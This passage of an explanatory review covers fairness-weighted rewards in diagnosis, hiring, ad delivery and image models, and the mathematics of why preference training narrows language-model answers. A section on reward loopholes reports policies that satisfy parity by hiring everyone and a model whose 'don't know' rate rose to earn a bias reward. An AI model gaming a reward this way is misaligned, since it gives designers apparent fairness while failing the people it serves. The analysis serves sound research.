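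Yang and colleagues ran two further tests with more training data. In one, they used data from COVID-19 patients in all four hospital groups and tried to equalise error rates between hospitals. In the other, they predicted how intensive care patients would be discharged and tried to equalise error rates between ethnic groups.

| Task and model | True positive spread, points | False positive spread, points | Specificity | AUC |
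|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals, group weights | 1.0 | 4.0 | 62.2% | 87.9% |
| Hospitals, no group weights | 3.5 | 6.3 | 55.3% | 85.5% |
| Hospitals, ordinary network | 2.2 | 6.5 | 67.6% | 89.1% |
| Discharge, group weights | 3.2 | 2.2 | 53.9% | 82.9% |
| Discharge, no group weights | 5.2 | 3.0 | 50.2% | 81.8% |
| Discharge, ordinary network | 3.3 | 3.7 | 60.0% | 84.7% |

In all five tests, the model with group weights had a smaller true positive spread than either alternative in the tables, and in four it also had a smaller false positive spread. This consistency is better evidence than any single figure, but most of the differences are small. In the hospital comparison, Bedfordshire also had only roughly 30 cases in the test set, so one more missed case there would lower its true positive rate by more than three points.

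A smaller spread can also hide harm to one group. *Reweighting is not Harmless* reports that in simulated data, the Kamiran and Calders weights raised the share of missed cases from 30.7% to 36.8% in the minority group, which had the higher prevalence. That rise accounted for about three-quarters of the narrowing between the groups, while overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. In the hospital comparison, Yang's thesis gives each hospital's true positive rate, and all four are between 87.8% and 90.6%. These rates are close to the 90% target, so the small spread does not hide poor performance at any one hospital.

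### Explanations for the result

Group weights did little to reduce bias in the ordinary models. In the ethnicity tests, they changed the ordinary network's true positive spread by at most one point and increased XGBoost's at all three sites, including from 13.3 to 21.4 points in Portsmouth. Yang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes better use of the weights. They argue that cross-entropy produces a learning signal from every example, so errors on the majority add up and dominate training, whereas a reward lets designers control when and how the network learns.

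This explanation is doubtful because their Q-network also learns by gradient descent on errors added up over a batch of patients, most of whom are white. Ending an episode early does affect which patients the network sees, but it cannot explain the difference between the two models, because the comparison model without group weights ended its episodes in the same way.

The ordinary models also had a different objective. Their weights multiply a patient's entire loss, so if a model can distinguish the group, the optimal prediction for that group stays the same. In the reinforcement-learning model, the weights multiply only the reward for correct answers, which moves the cut-off. A fairer comparison would train an ordinary network to predict the same rewards, without episodes or later rewards. If its error rates were just as even across groups, the benefit would come from how correct answers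 are rewarded and not from reinforcement learning.

Extreme weights also make training noisy. When the four ethnic groups are weighted equally, an average over the 14,949 training patients is only as precise as an unweighted average over about 530. This may be why the weights made XGBoost's performance less even across groups, since its trees could depend heavily on a few of the 43 Chinese patients.

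Yang's thesis mentions another apparent advantage of reinforcement learning. In the hospital comparison, its final score cut-offs were between 0.46 and 0.49, close to the default of 0.5, while the other methods needed cut-offs between 0.01 and 0.31. Yang suggests that less adjustment may help a model work in new hospitals. A simpler explanation for the difference is that the reward penalises a missed case much more than a false alarm, so a positive and a negative diagnosis have equal expected rewards when the patient's risk is low. The ordinary models estimate the risk itself and need a low cut-off to find 90% of cases.

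None of the models fully achieved equalised odds. Yang and colleagues think imbalanced training data may be one reason, and point to earlier work on adversarial training in which balanced data had a much stronger effect on fairness. They suggest balanced datasets for future models, if there are enough data.

Balancing the Oxford data by discarding patients would leave 43 from each group, or 172 in total, of whom about 19 would have COVID-19. A useful balanced dataset would need many more patients from the smaller groups. With four equal groups, every group weight λₘ would be 0.5 and the cut-off would be about 30% for everyone. The part of the reward that Yang and colleagues designed to reduce bias would then no longer distinguish between groups, so the improvement would come from the data.

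### Follow-up studies

The closest follow-up comes from the same research group. In *Mitigating machine learning bias between high income and low–middle income countries*, Yang, Clifton and colleagues (2024) added patients from an infectious-disease hospital in Ho Chi Minh City to those from the four British hospital groups. About 75% of the Vietnamese patients had COVID-19, compared with 4% to 12% of the British patients. The Vietnamese patients made up 2.6% of the training data.

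The model with group-weighted rewards had a true positive spread of 5.6 points between hospitals, compared with 7.5 for an ordinary network. An ordinary network trained without respiratory rate had slightly smaller spreads than the group-weighted model, with 5.2 points for true positives and 19.6 against 20.4 for false positives, but its AUC was lower, at 83.9% against 85.8%. The researchers suspect that staff on the busy Vietnamese wards did not always count breaths carefully unless a patient looked unwell. Part of the gap between hospitals may therefore come from how they recorded respiratory rate, and either removing that feature or changing the reward reduced the gap. The study did not test reinforcement learning without group weights, so it cannot show how much the weights contributed.

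*EQPO* (Dai, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tries group-weighted rewards on models that read medical images and answer in text. It starts from a standard method that generates several answers to each question, gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, and scores each answer by how far its reward is above or below the average for that question. *EQPO* increases these scores for patients from groups that are small or that the model often gets wrong. If one group is 100 times larger than another and the model does equally well on both, the smaller group's influence on training rises from about 1% to 9%.

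Unlike the reward in the COVID-19 trial, these weights apply to both correct and wrong answers, so they work like ordinary reweighting. They also cannot help when every answer to a question is wrong, which is where the model most needs to learn, because every score is then zero and a larger weight leaves it at zero.

Dai and colleagues tested the method on seven collections of medical images. On one model, QoQ-Med3-8B, the equal opportunity gap fell from 10.4 points with standard rewards to 5.5 with the new weights, while accuracy rose from 76.6% to 78.7%. Resampling the training data to balance the groups reduced the gap to 6.8 points. On another model, MedGemma-4B, the gap was 6.5 points with standard rewards and 6.7 with either the new weights or resampling.

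## Trials of rewards that count groups in advertising, hiring and other repeated decisions

The COVID-19 model's diagnoses had no effect on its training data, because the hospital already knew every patient's test result. But an employer learns whether an applicant is good enough only by interviewing them. When a model chooses whom to interview, its choices determine the data it is later trained on, so the training objective affects the data as well as the model.

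Suppose an employer has interviewed 400 people from group A and hired 10% of them. It has interviewed only ten people from group B, where the true share of people good enough to hire is 15%. There is about a one in five chance (0.85¹⁰) that none of those ten was good enough. If none was, a model fitted to these records will predict a rate near zero for group B. An employer who interviews only the top-ranked applicants will then never interview anyone else from that group, so the error will never be corrected, even though every record is accurate. An employer who wanted the most good hires over several years would interview a few more people from group B to get a better estimate of its rate.

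Decisions can also change the people they affect. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which fixed fairness rules harmed the groups they were meant to protect when decisions had later effects. For example, a lender that must approve equal shares of applicants from two groups may lend to more people who default, which damages their credit records when they next apply.

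### A hiring rule that rewards uncertainty

One remedy is to add a bonus for applicants about whom the model knows little. Rules of this kind, called upper confidence bound rules, rank each applicant by

predicted chance of being hired + α × uncertainty,

where α sets how much the employer values learning. If *x* is the list of an applicant's features, a common measure of uncertainty is √(*x*ᵀ*V*⁻¹*x*), where *V* is the sum of *xx*ᵀ over everyone already interviewed. If the only feature is the applicant's group, this equals 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of past interviews in that group.

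With α at 0.4, group A in the example scores 10% + 2% = 12%. Group B scores 0% + 12.6%, so the employer interviews someone from group B. If that interview and the next one fail, group B's score drops to 11.5% and the employer goes back to group A. About 270 interviews later, group A's bonus has shrunk enough that the employer tries group B again. If the interviews with group B succeed instead, its predicted rate rises and the employer keeps interviewing its members.

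Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested such a rule in *Hiring as Exploration*, using 88,666 applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a large American company. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on their résumés alone, and the company hired only a tenth of those they interviewed. The researchers trained a model on applications from 2016 and 2017 to predict who would be hired if interviewed. They simulated choosing among applicants from January 2018 to April 2019, either by the prediction alone or by the prediction plus the bonus, and updated both versions as results came in.

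| Who or what chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic interviewees | Interviewees hired (estimated for the models) |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Prediction alone | 4.2% | 32% |
| Prediction plus bonus | 24.3% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. Compared with the recruiters' choices, ordinary prediction cut their share of interviews by more than half, while the bonus more than doubled it. The bonus had no term for diversity. According to HR Dive, it went to applicants with features such as unusual college majors, locations or work histories.

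Both versions had the same applicants and starting data, so this is strong evidence that the objective can change who gets an interview. But the two versions then learned from different interviews, so later differences between them could come from the data as well as the objective.

Li and colleagues' conclusion that a company need not sacrifice quality for diversity is true in comparison with its recruiters, but the bonus led to about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than ordinary prediction. Some of that loss may be made up later, since exploration improves hiring only when the employer uses what it learns. In an extension to the 2020 working paper, Li and colleagues simulated changes in applicants' quality over time, and the models with a bonus detected them more effectively.

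### Estimating the results of interviews that never happened

The hiring rates for the two models are estimates, because the models often chose people whom the recruiters had rejected. Li and colleagues addressed this problem in three ways.

They first looked at the applicants who got interviews. Those with high scores from either model were much more likely to be hired than those with low scores. The researchers also built a model of the recruiters' own preferences, and its scores had almost no relationship with hiring, or a slightly negative one. But this comparison leaves out everyone the recruiters rejected, and the recruiters might have been good at spotting the worst applicants.

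The figures in the table come from reweighting. If one in 20 applicants with a certain kind of résumé got an interview, each interviewee of that kind is counted 20 times. This gives the right average as long as the recruiters did not base their choices on anything missing from the data. That is plausible because they never met the applicants and saw largely the same information as the researchers.

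The third approach tests that assumption. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were stricter than others. If recruiters could see hidden signs of quality, applicants whom strict recruiters let through should have done better in interviews than those whom lenient recruiters let through, but they did not. Li and colleagues also looked at borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they had a lenient recruiter. Those who scored high on the model with the bonus were more likely to be hired and more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

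These checks make the ranking of the three methods fairly convincing, though less so than an experiment in which the company had used the models. A more basic limit is that the label "hired" means the company made an offer and the applicant accepted, so any prejudice among the interviewers is part of what the models learn to predict. Job ratings and promotions, which the researchers had for only a few employees, tentatively supported the models' choices.

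### Meta's correction for housing advertisements

The bonus in the hiring study raised minority applicants' share indirectly, whereas Meta's Variance Reduction System measures the gap between groups and is designed to close it. In 2022 the US Justice Department accused Meta of discrimination in delivering housing advertisements, and the two sides settled. Meta introduced the system for these advertisements in January 2023 and said it would extend it to job and credit advertisements.

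Meta's system compares the people who see an advertisement with the eligible audience, which is everyone the advertiser's targeting allows to see it. If women are 50% of the eligible audience but only 42% of the views, the gap is 8 percentage points. Meta does not record users' race, so it estimates the racial mix from surnames and postcodes. Once an advertisement has enough views, the system measures its gaps, adding random noise to protect privacy. A policy trained by reinforcement learning then adjusts the advertisement's bids in later auctions to bring the mix of viewers closer to that of the eligible audience. The policy uses group totals instead of each viewer's recorded sex or race.

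The Justice Department announced in January 2023 that, by the end of that year, the gap had to be no more than 10 points for 91.7% of the covered housing advertisements measured by sex, and for 81% measured by estimated race or ethnicity. Court oversight was to last until 27 June 2026.

Imana and colleagues, who had earlier audited job advertisements on Facebook, tested the system from outside in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025). The system reduced the gaps, but it also raised the cost of reaching each person, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. They argue that this is partly because the settlement's terms count views instead of people. If an advertisement has 600 views by men and 400 by women, Meta can close the gap by showing it more often to the same women or by showing it to fewer men, without reaching any more women. The researchers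 also describe an alternative that reached more people in every group at a lower cost.

### Performance and fairness as separate goals

A designer who adds a fairness term to a reward has to decide in advance how much weight to give the term. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by keeping performance and fairness as separate goals. The system learns a range of policies with different trade-offs, and the people responsible choose among them afterwards.

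Each fairness goal is scored as the negative of a gap between groups, such as the gap in hiring rates for statistical parity, so a perfect score is zero. A single decision has no rate, so the system calculates the gap over a sliding window of recent decisions, typically the last 500 or 1,000. The researchers also used measures of individual fairness, which compare how similar people are treated, regardless of their group.

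In their hiring simulation, applicants drawn from Belgian population statistics arrive one at a time, and the system builds a team of 100. Each applicant has a score between −1 and 1 for how much they would improve the team. Hiring someone earns that score minus 0.5, and rejecting them earns 0.5 minus the score, with a little noise. An ordinary Q-network trained only on this reward earned up to 46.5 in total.

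Cimpean and colleagues' detailed results for hiring do not support their description of the loss of performance from adding fairness goals as minor. When the system was trained for performance, parity between men and women, and individual fairness together, the representative policies scored between 18 and 41 points below the maximum, a loss of 39% to 89%. There was also little unfairness between men and women to remove. One policy trained on performance alone came within 0.02 points of the maximum, and its gap in hiring rates, added up over the whole simulation, was 1.1, compared with 1.0 for the best-performing policy with the extra goals. The extra goals mainly improved the treatment of similar individuals.

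Part of this loss may come from an incomplete search. The system was supposed to find the best policy for every trade-off, including the one that puts performance first, but none of the representative policies performed nearly as well as one trained for performance alone. A better search might find compromises that lose less performance.

The trade-off is clearer in the fraud simulation, where the system decides which card payments to check and should check customers on two continents equally often. The best reward from ordinary training was 906. A company could reasonably prefer either a policy that fell 82 points short of that and had a total gap of 25.6 in how often it checked the two groups, or one that fell 280 points short and cut the gap to 6.2.

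Cimpean and colleagues then biased the reward. In one version of the hiring simulation, men were worth an extra 0.1 points, and in another, only Belgian men were. Gaps between men and women stayed small with parity and individual fairness still among the goals. The result was similar when they added 0.1 points for payments from one continent in the fraud simulation. This suggests that an explicit fairness goal can offset a moderate bias elsewhere in the objective, but the evidence is weak because the researchers did not report results for the biased rewards without the fairness goals. Performance was slightly higher under the biased rewards, but this is also hard to interpret because the extra points raise the total by themselves.

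For designers who want a single score, Siddique and colleagues use a formula from welfare economics that sorts the groups' results from worst to best and gives the worst the most weight. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, results of 2 and 10 score 4.7, while results of 5 and 6 score 5.3, although their sum is smaller. Nobody has to say in advance which group needs help. But the best next decision depends on how much each group has already received, so a policy based only on the current case cannot always choose correctly. Their method therefore keeps a running total for each group and uses it to adjust the choices of an already trained policy.

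### Rewarding answers that go against a model's habit

Keeping a running count can also reduce stereotyping in models that answer questions. If a model is asked which person is the doctor in a picture of a male doctor and a female doctor, and it identifies only one of them, it should pick the man and the woman equally often. Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) found in *DSO* that vision-language models, which process pictures as well as text, tend to follow stereotypes instead.

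The Direct Steering Optimization method checks whether most of a model's answers for each occupation follow the stereotype or go against it. An answer on the majority side gets a reward of −1, and an answer on the other side gets +1. If 70% of answers about doctors pick the man, the average reward is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, the negative of the gap between the two shares. The highest possible average is zero, when the answers split evenly. If training overshoots and the model starts to favour women, answers that pick the woman get −1 and answers that pick the man get +1.

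Training keeps the model's own parameters fixed and learns small adjustments to the numbers that pass between its layers. It penalizes the size of the adjustments and limits how far the output probabilities may move from the original ones. Users can set the strength of the adjustments anywhere from zero to full. The table gives results at full strength for five models. Bias is the average gap between stereotypical and opposite answers for each occupation. Accuracy is measured on pictures in which only one of the two people has the occupation, and the last column gives scores on a general test of knowledge and reasoning about images.

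| Model | Bias | Accuracy | General test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.5% → 15.0% | 95.4% → 95.4% | 46.7% → 47.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 26.9% → 10.7% | 92.4% → 82.8% | 40.2% → 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B VL | 25.8% → 8.7% | 96.5% → 80.0% | 46.0% → 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B VL | 32.7% → 15.9% | 95.7% → 94.0% | 41.3% → 36.0% |
| Llama 11B VL | 30.2% → 23.4% | 94.8% → 88.0% | 37.0% → 36.6% |

The loss of accuracy varied widely between models. Gemma-3-12B had no measurable loss, while Qwen2.5-7B VL became 16 percentage points less accurate at recognising the right person, even when there was only one. At a fifth of full strength, the Qwen model's bias still fell to 15.4%, and it lost less than a percentage point of accuracy. Prompting the models to be unbiased made little difference for most of them and made Llama's bias worse.

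### How a reward can be met without helping anyone

The most common objection to such rewards is that a model can score well on them in ways nobody wanted. Potential-based shaping avoids this risk, but only by leaving the best policy unchanged.

Poor hiring policies can easily satisfy statistical parity. An employer can hire good men and random women in equal proportions, and Cimpean and colleagues warn that the women's poorer results could later be used to argue for hiring more men. Treating every applicant the same also satisfies statistical parity. When the researchers' simulation gave men extra points, one learned policy had no gap between men and women in hiring rates, true positive rates or false positive rates. Its other scores are what one would expect if it had hired every applicant, and its reward was 36 points below the maximum of 46.5.

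Direct Steering Optimization may have a similar loophole. The researchers' proof that the reward measures bias assumes that every answer either follows the stereotype or goes against it. But the reward gives +1 to anything other than a majority answer, so a model that always replied "I don't know" would score higher than one that split its answers evenly. In a text-only test, the models had to say whom a pronoun referred to. Bias in Qwen2.5-3B fell from 60.4% to 5.9%, but its "don't know" rate on sentences with a clear answer rose from 13.6% to 45.6%. Its reported accuracy rose to 99.7%, which must exclude refusals. When they are counted, the share of clear sentences it got right fell from about 76% to 54%. Monteiro Paes and colleagues interpret this as the model becoming more cautious. The larger Qwen2.5-7B achieved a similar reduction in bias with far fewer refusals, so refusing is not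 the only way to earn the reward.

Such tricks are easier to notice when a system treats performance and the gap between groups as separate goals. A low gap with a large loss of performance, as in the policy that seems to have hired everyone, is a warning sign. A designer can also choose a standard that depends on qualifications, such as equal opportunity, but an employer would then need to estimate how qualified its rejected applicants were, using estimates like those in the hiring study.

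### Groups that nobody counts

A reward that counts men and women can leave a subgroup worse off. Suppose an employer gets 100 applications from each of four groups and hires 50 Belgian men, 10 foreign men, 10 Belgian women and 50 foreign women. Men and women are hired at the same rate, 30%, and so are Belgians and foreigners. Yet Belgian women are only a fifth as likely to be hired as Belgian men.

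Averages can hide opposite biases in the same way. A model that always picks the man, whether the question is about a doctor or a nurse, follows the stereotype half the time, so its overall gap is zero. Monteiro Paes and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they tested one of the older steering methods on Gemma-3-12B. It cut the overall gap from 18.3% to 8.2%, but the average gap within occupations grew from 26.5% to 30.9%. Their own method therefore rewards balance within each occupation, though it still counts only two genders and doesn't account for race or age.

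Counting every smaller group as well is difficult because ten characteristics with two values each make 1,024 groups, many of them almost empty. Cimpean and colleagues suggest adding individual fairness, which compares similar applicants and so does not require a list of groups. To test this, they simulated a population in which foreign women were 5% of applicants. Gaps in treatment stayed small, but the group measures they report compare all men with all women, so foreign women could have done worse without affecting those measures. Individual fairness also depends on how similarity is measured. In the fraud simulation, one of the three similarity measures gave very different results from the other two.

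### Laws against using group membership

Using a reward that depends on a person's race or sex may itself be illegal discrimination. American employers face legal challenges if they reserve interviews for particular groups, and in many settings they are not allowed to collect the information needed to apply such a rule.

Li and colleagues repeated their hiring test without giving the model any information about race, ethnicity or gender. The bonus still led to more interviews for Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had given them, because it also rewards other unusual features. The main change was that the model chose more Asian and fewer white applicants. The version with the bonus also selected better applicants than an ordinary model with quotas for each group. An employer could therefore adopt it purely to find good staff, although a rule that never uses race can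 still be challenged over its effects.

Another approach penalises a model for using protected characteristics rather than for producing unequal results. In *A Multi-Component Reward Function with Policy Gradient for Automated Feature Selection*, Khadka and Paudel (2025) trained a system to choose the features for a model that predicts loan defaults. Its reward is the model's AUC minus a penalty for each protected feature, such as age, gender or marital status, and a smaller penalty for each feature that correlates with them. The chosen features included none of these three and predicted defaults better than two standard models did. But the reward also included a bonus for using an applicant's total income, which Khadka and Paudel name as a possible stand-in for protected characteristics. They measured bias by the features chosen, not by the errors or loan decisions for each group, so a lender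 could score well and still turn down one group far more often than another. Detecting this requires the group data that the lender has avoided using.

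## Mathematical and experimental work on why preference training narrows a language model's answers

The designers of the hiring and lending systems could write their rewards as formulas. Nobody has a formula for a good poem or a fair answer to a political question, so developers of language models usually train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and use its scores as the reward. Language models tend to give less varied answers after this training. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) documents an extreme case, in which instruction-tuned models choosing between options that should be equally likely gave the same option in more than 94% of calls, although they could describe the correct distribution. Some researchers attribute the narrowing to the training objective, and others to the people who compare the answers.

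### The optimum of preference training

Developers start with a pretrained model and usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They then show people pairs of answers to the same question and record which one each person prefers. From these choices a reward model learns to give every answer a score *r*, chosen so that

share of people who prefer A to B = exp(*r*(A)) / [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))].

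If 60% of people prefer A, the two scores must differ by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In the last step, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model changes so as to maximise

average of *r*(*y*) − β × average of log[π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)].

Here π(*y*) is the probability that the model now gives answer *y*, π₀(*y*) is the same probability for the reference model, which is the model before this step, and both averages are over the current model's answers. The second average is the KL penalty, and β sets its weight. The penalty is zero if the model has not changed, and it keeps the model close to ordinary language, where the reward model's scores are more reliable.

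To find the optimum, define

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for *r*(*y*) and substituting the result into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

β log *Z* − β × average of log[π(*y*)/π\*(*y*)].

The first term is a constant. The average in the second term is never negative and equals zero only when π = π\*, so π\* is the optimum. For two answers A and B, the odds of A against B under π\* are therefore the reference model's odds multiplied by people's odds raised to the power 1/β.

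Suppose people prefer A to B by 60 to 40 (odds of 1.5), and the reference model gives A a probability of 70% (odds of 7/3). With β = 1, the optimal odds are 7/3 × 1.5 = 3.5, so A gets 78%. With β = 0.1, the optimal odds are 7/3 × 1.5¹⁰, or about 135, so A gets 99.3%. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) describes preferences being raised to the 10th or 100th power in this way. It finds the same optimum for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model.

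### Why a perfect reward model is not enough

The reward model in this example predicts people's choices perfectly. Real reward models make mistakes and can inherit values from the models they are built on, but *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that even with a perfect reward model, the optimum of the training objective would not match people's preferences.

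No value of β gives A 60% in the example. A very large β leaves A at the reference model's 70%, and any smaller value pushes it higher. If the reference model had given A only 30%, a β of about 0.32 would produce 60%, but another question would need a different value. With β = 1 in that case, A would get 39%, so the model would favour the answer that most people like less. At moderate values of β, the bias is therefore towards the answer the reference model already favoured, which may not be the majority's choice.

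The optimum matches people's preferences on every question only if β is 1 and the reference model gives all answers the same probability, which no useful language model does. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing the KL penalty with related measures of distance does not remove the bias. Stopping training early reduces the bias, but training still moves the model toward a biased optimum.

They use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which the reference model gives nearly all the probability to one answer and the minority's preference almost disappears. To see how common this is, they had two models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, write two answers to each prompt. The reference model's split between the two answers was usually close to 100% to 0%, while the reward model's preferences were much more even.

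They suspect that length explains much of this. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the words and word fragments that the model writes one at a time. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a 20-token answer is 87 times as likely as a 40-token answer. But the same view can be worded in many ways, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all those wordings. An extreme ratio between the probabilities of two particular texts is therefore weak evidence that the model strongly favours one opinion.

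*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability. The model's answers can still narrow, because that probability can be small. In the example with β = 0.1, B keeps 0.7%, so a user who asked the question 100 times would have nearly an even chance of never seeing it.

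### A penalty that matches preferences

Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with an entropy term, which measures how spread out the model's answers are and depends only on its current probabilities. The objective becomes the average of *r*(*y*) − log π(*y*). Apart from a constant, this is the ordinary objective with β = 1 and a reference model that gives every answer the same probability. The optimum is therefore exp(*r*(*y*)) divided by the sum of exp(*r*) over all answers, which gives A exactly 60% in the example. Xiao and colleagues also prove that entropy is the only such term that gives this optimum, apart from additions that do not affect it.

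The proof assumes that the scores describe people's choices correctly, that the model can represent any distribution of answers, and that training finds the best one. The first assumption is stronger than it looks. Suppose answer A has two wordings that people like equally, and 60% of people prefer either wording to answer B. The formula gives each wording of A 37.5% and B 25%, so the view behind A gets 75% instead of 60% because it has two wordings. The method matches preferences between texts, and it matches preferences between views only if each view has the same number of good wordings.

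The plain version also failed in practice. OPT-1.3B produced unreadable text. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable each token is, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. Most strings of tokens are nonsense that the reward model has never scored, and the entropy term rewards the language model for spreading its probability over them. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the new term only to answers that are likely enough under the reference model, and keep a KL penalty for the rest.

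They tested this version with a public dataset of 112,000 training examples. For each test prompt, they compared the language model's split between two answers with the reward model's. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B with β = 1 and one of the better cut-offs for "likely enough".

| | KL penalty | Preference matching |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the reward model's preferences | 2.23 | 1.57 |
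| Average length, in tokens | 108 | 254 |
| Entropy | 1.05 | 0.79 |
| Perplexity | 4.82 | 5.64 |

The divergence fell by about 30%, and for OPT-1.3B by 41%, from 1.16 to 0.68. But it is measured against the reward model, so the experiment doesn't establish that the answers came closer to what people prefer. The answers also more than doubled in length, which by itself changes their relative probabilities. Measured entropy went down, although the method is supposed to raise it. The mathematics of preference matching is convincing for small sets of answers, but there is only weak evidence that the method makes a chatbot's views more representative.

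### When the objective asks for a single answer

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, make the broadest case against the objective. They find that under settings developers commonly use, the optimum is narrow in two ways, even with unlimited computing power and perfect training.

Small differences in reward can narrow a model's answers. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, a β of 0.001 makes the better one about 10⁴³ times as likely. Answers can also lack variety when rewards are equal, as in mathematics, where every correct answer typically earns 1. The optimum then keeps the reference model's odds between correct answers, whatever β is, so a correct answer that was much rarer than another stays much rarer.

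*Beyond Mode Collapse* instead blames the direction in which the KL divergence compares two distributions. The usual "reverse" direction averages over the trained model's own answers and has a reputation for settling on one peak. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this reputation comes from models too simple to represent several peaks. A large network can match a target with many peaks using either direction, so the outcome depends on whether the objective specifies such a target.

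Their remedy gives every answer *y* that scores above a threshold the reward of the most typical good answer, *z*, plus β × log[π₀(*z*)/π₀(*y*)]. This bonus cancels the higher probability that the reference model gives *z*, so all good answers have the same probability at the optimum. In the example with β = 0.1, if both answers pass the threshold, B's reward is 0.085 higher than A's and each answer has a probability of 50% at the optimum.

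GX-Chen and colleagues first trained the model Qwen2.5-3B to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. With ordinary training, all but one of the runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the model had favoured from the start. With the changed reward, many runs produced both numbers about equally often. The results on creative questions were less clear. The average number of distinct answers was 4.01 before training, 3.88 after one standard method, and 4.14 or 4.62 with the changed reward, depending on the direction of the KL penalty. Only the increase to 4.62 clearly exceeds the margin of error. A measure based on differences in meaning fell from 0.22 to about 0.19 with or without the changed reward.

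### Why training can narrow answers more than its optimum does

The ordinary runs in the 1-or-2 test are puzzling, because rewards were equal and the optimum should have kept the original odds. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation that concerns the route to the optimum. When a model maximises its average reward by small steps, the push towards each answer is proportional to

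probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward).

Suppose a model gives correct answer A 50% of the time, correct answer B 30% and wrong answers 20%. Correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average reward is 0.8. Training pushes the model toward each correct answer in proportion to the answer's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. This is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for A and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for B. A's lead over B grows although both earn the same reward, and that lead keeps A's next push larger than B's.

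Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable, even with equal rewards. The formula supports a weaker claim, because both pushes shrink towards zero as wrong answers disappear and the average reward approaches 1. In the example, A's share of the correct answers rises from 62.5% to about 75% as wrong answers fall from 20% to 2%. If every possible answer earned the same reward, the probabilities would not change. A KL penalty also pulls the odds back towards the reference model's, though a weak one does so slowly.

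d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, agree that equal rewards do not themselves favour concentration and that the training process produces it. They built puzzles with several correct solutions, such as colouring a graph, and measured how often two correct answers differ. For Qwen2.5-3B, this share fell after reinforcement learning in 14 of 15 comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved the harder colouring puzzles every time in 1,024 attempts, but eight attempts at a puzzle produced only 1.16 different colourings on average.

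Sinha and colleagues' remedy divides the reward for each outcome by how often that outcome appears in the current batch, which removes the advantage of being common. On three tasks in which several hypotheses fit the evidence, it raised the share of valid hypotheses that the model found from 16% to 44%, from 32% to 90% and from 10% to 61%. Their results in drug design are harder to judge because the standard method performed so differently in another paper. On one task, the standard method found a single good molecule in 5,000 evaluations, but in GX-Chen and colleagues' version of that task it found 100 in about 1,430.

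This remedy is hard to transfer to preference training. Two jokes seldom match word for word, so someone has to decide which ones count as the same outcome. The optimum also makes each answer's probability proportional to its reward, but only the differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful. Scores of 1.41 and 1 for answers A and B represent the same preference as scores of 10.41 and 10, yet the first pair would give A a probability of 58% and the second 51%.

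### Annotators' preference for typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, put the blame on the data. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process. If the people who compare answers do too, the reward model will learn to favour typical text. Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

*r*(*y*) = true quality of *y* + α log π₀(*y*),

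with the pretrained model's probability as the measure of how typical an answer is. The number α is the strength of what they call typicality bias.

They estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. For 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, they checked whether the more typical answer was rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, another large model, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer that was unusually typical compared with its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to get the higher helpfulness rating than one that was unusually untypical.

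Four other preference datasets show the same tendency, though more weakly. Depending on the dataset and the model, the preferred answer was also the more typical one in 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of these datasets, so human psychology can't explain all of these results. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. A clear, well-organised answer may be both more typical and more helpful, in which case α would partly reflect good judgement.

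Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π\*(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β).

Among answers of equal quality, typicality bias raises the reference model's probabilities to a power above one. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the power is 6.7, which would raise an answer's share from 70% to 99.7%.

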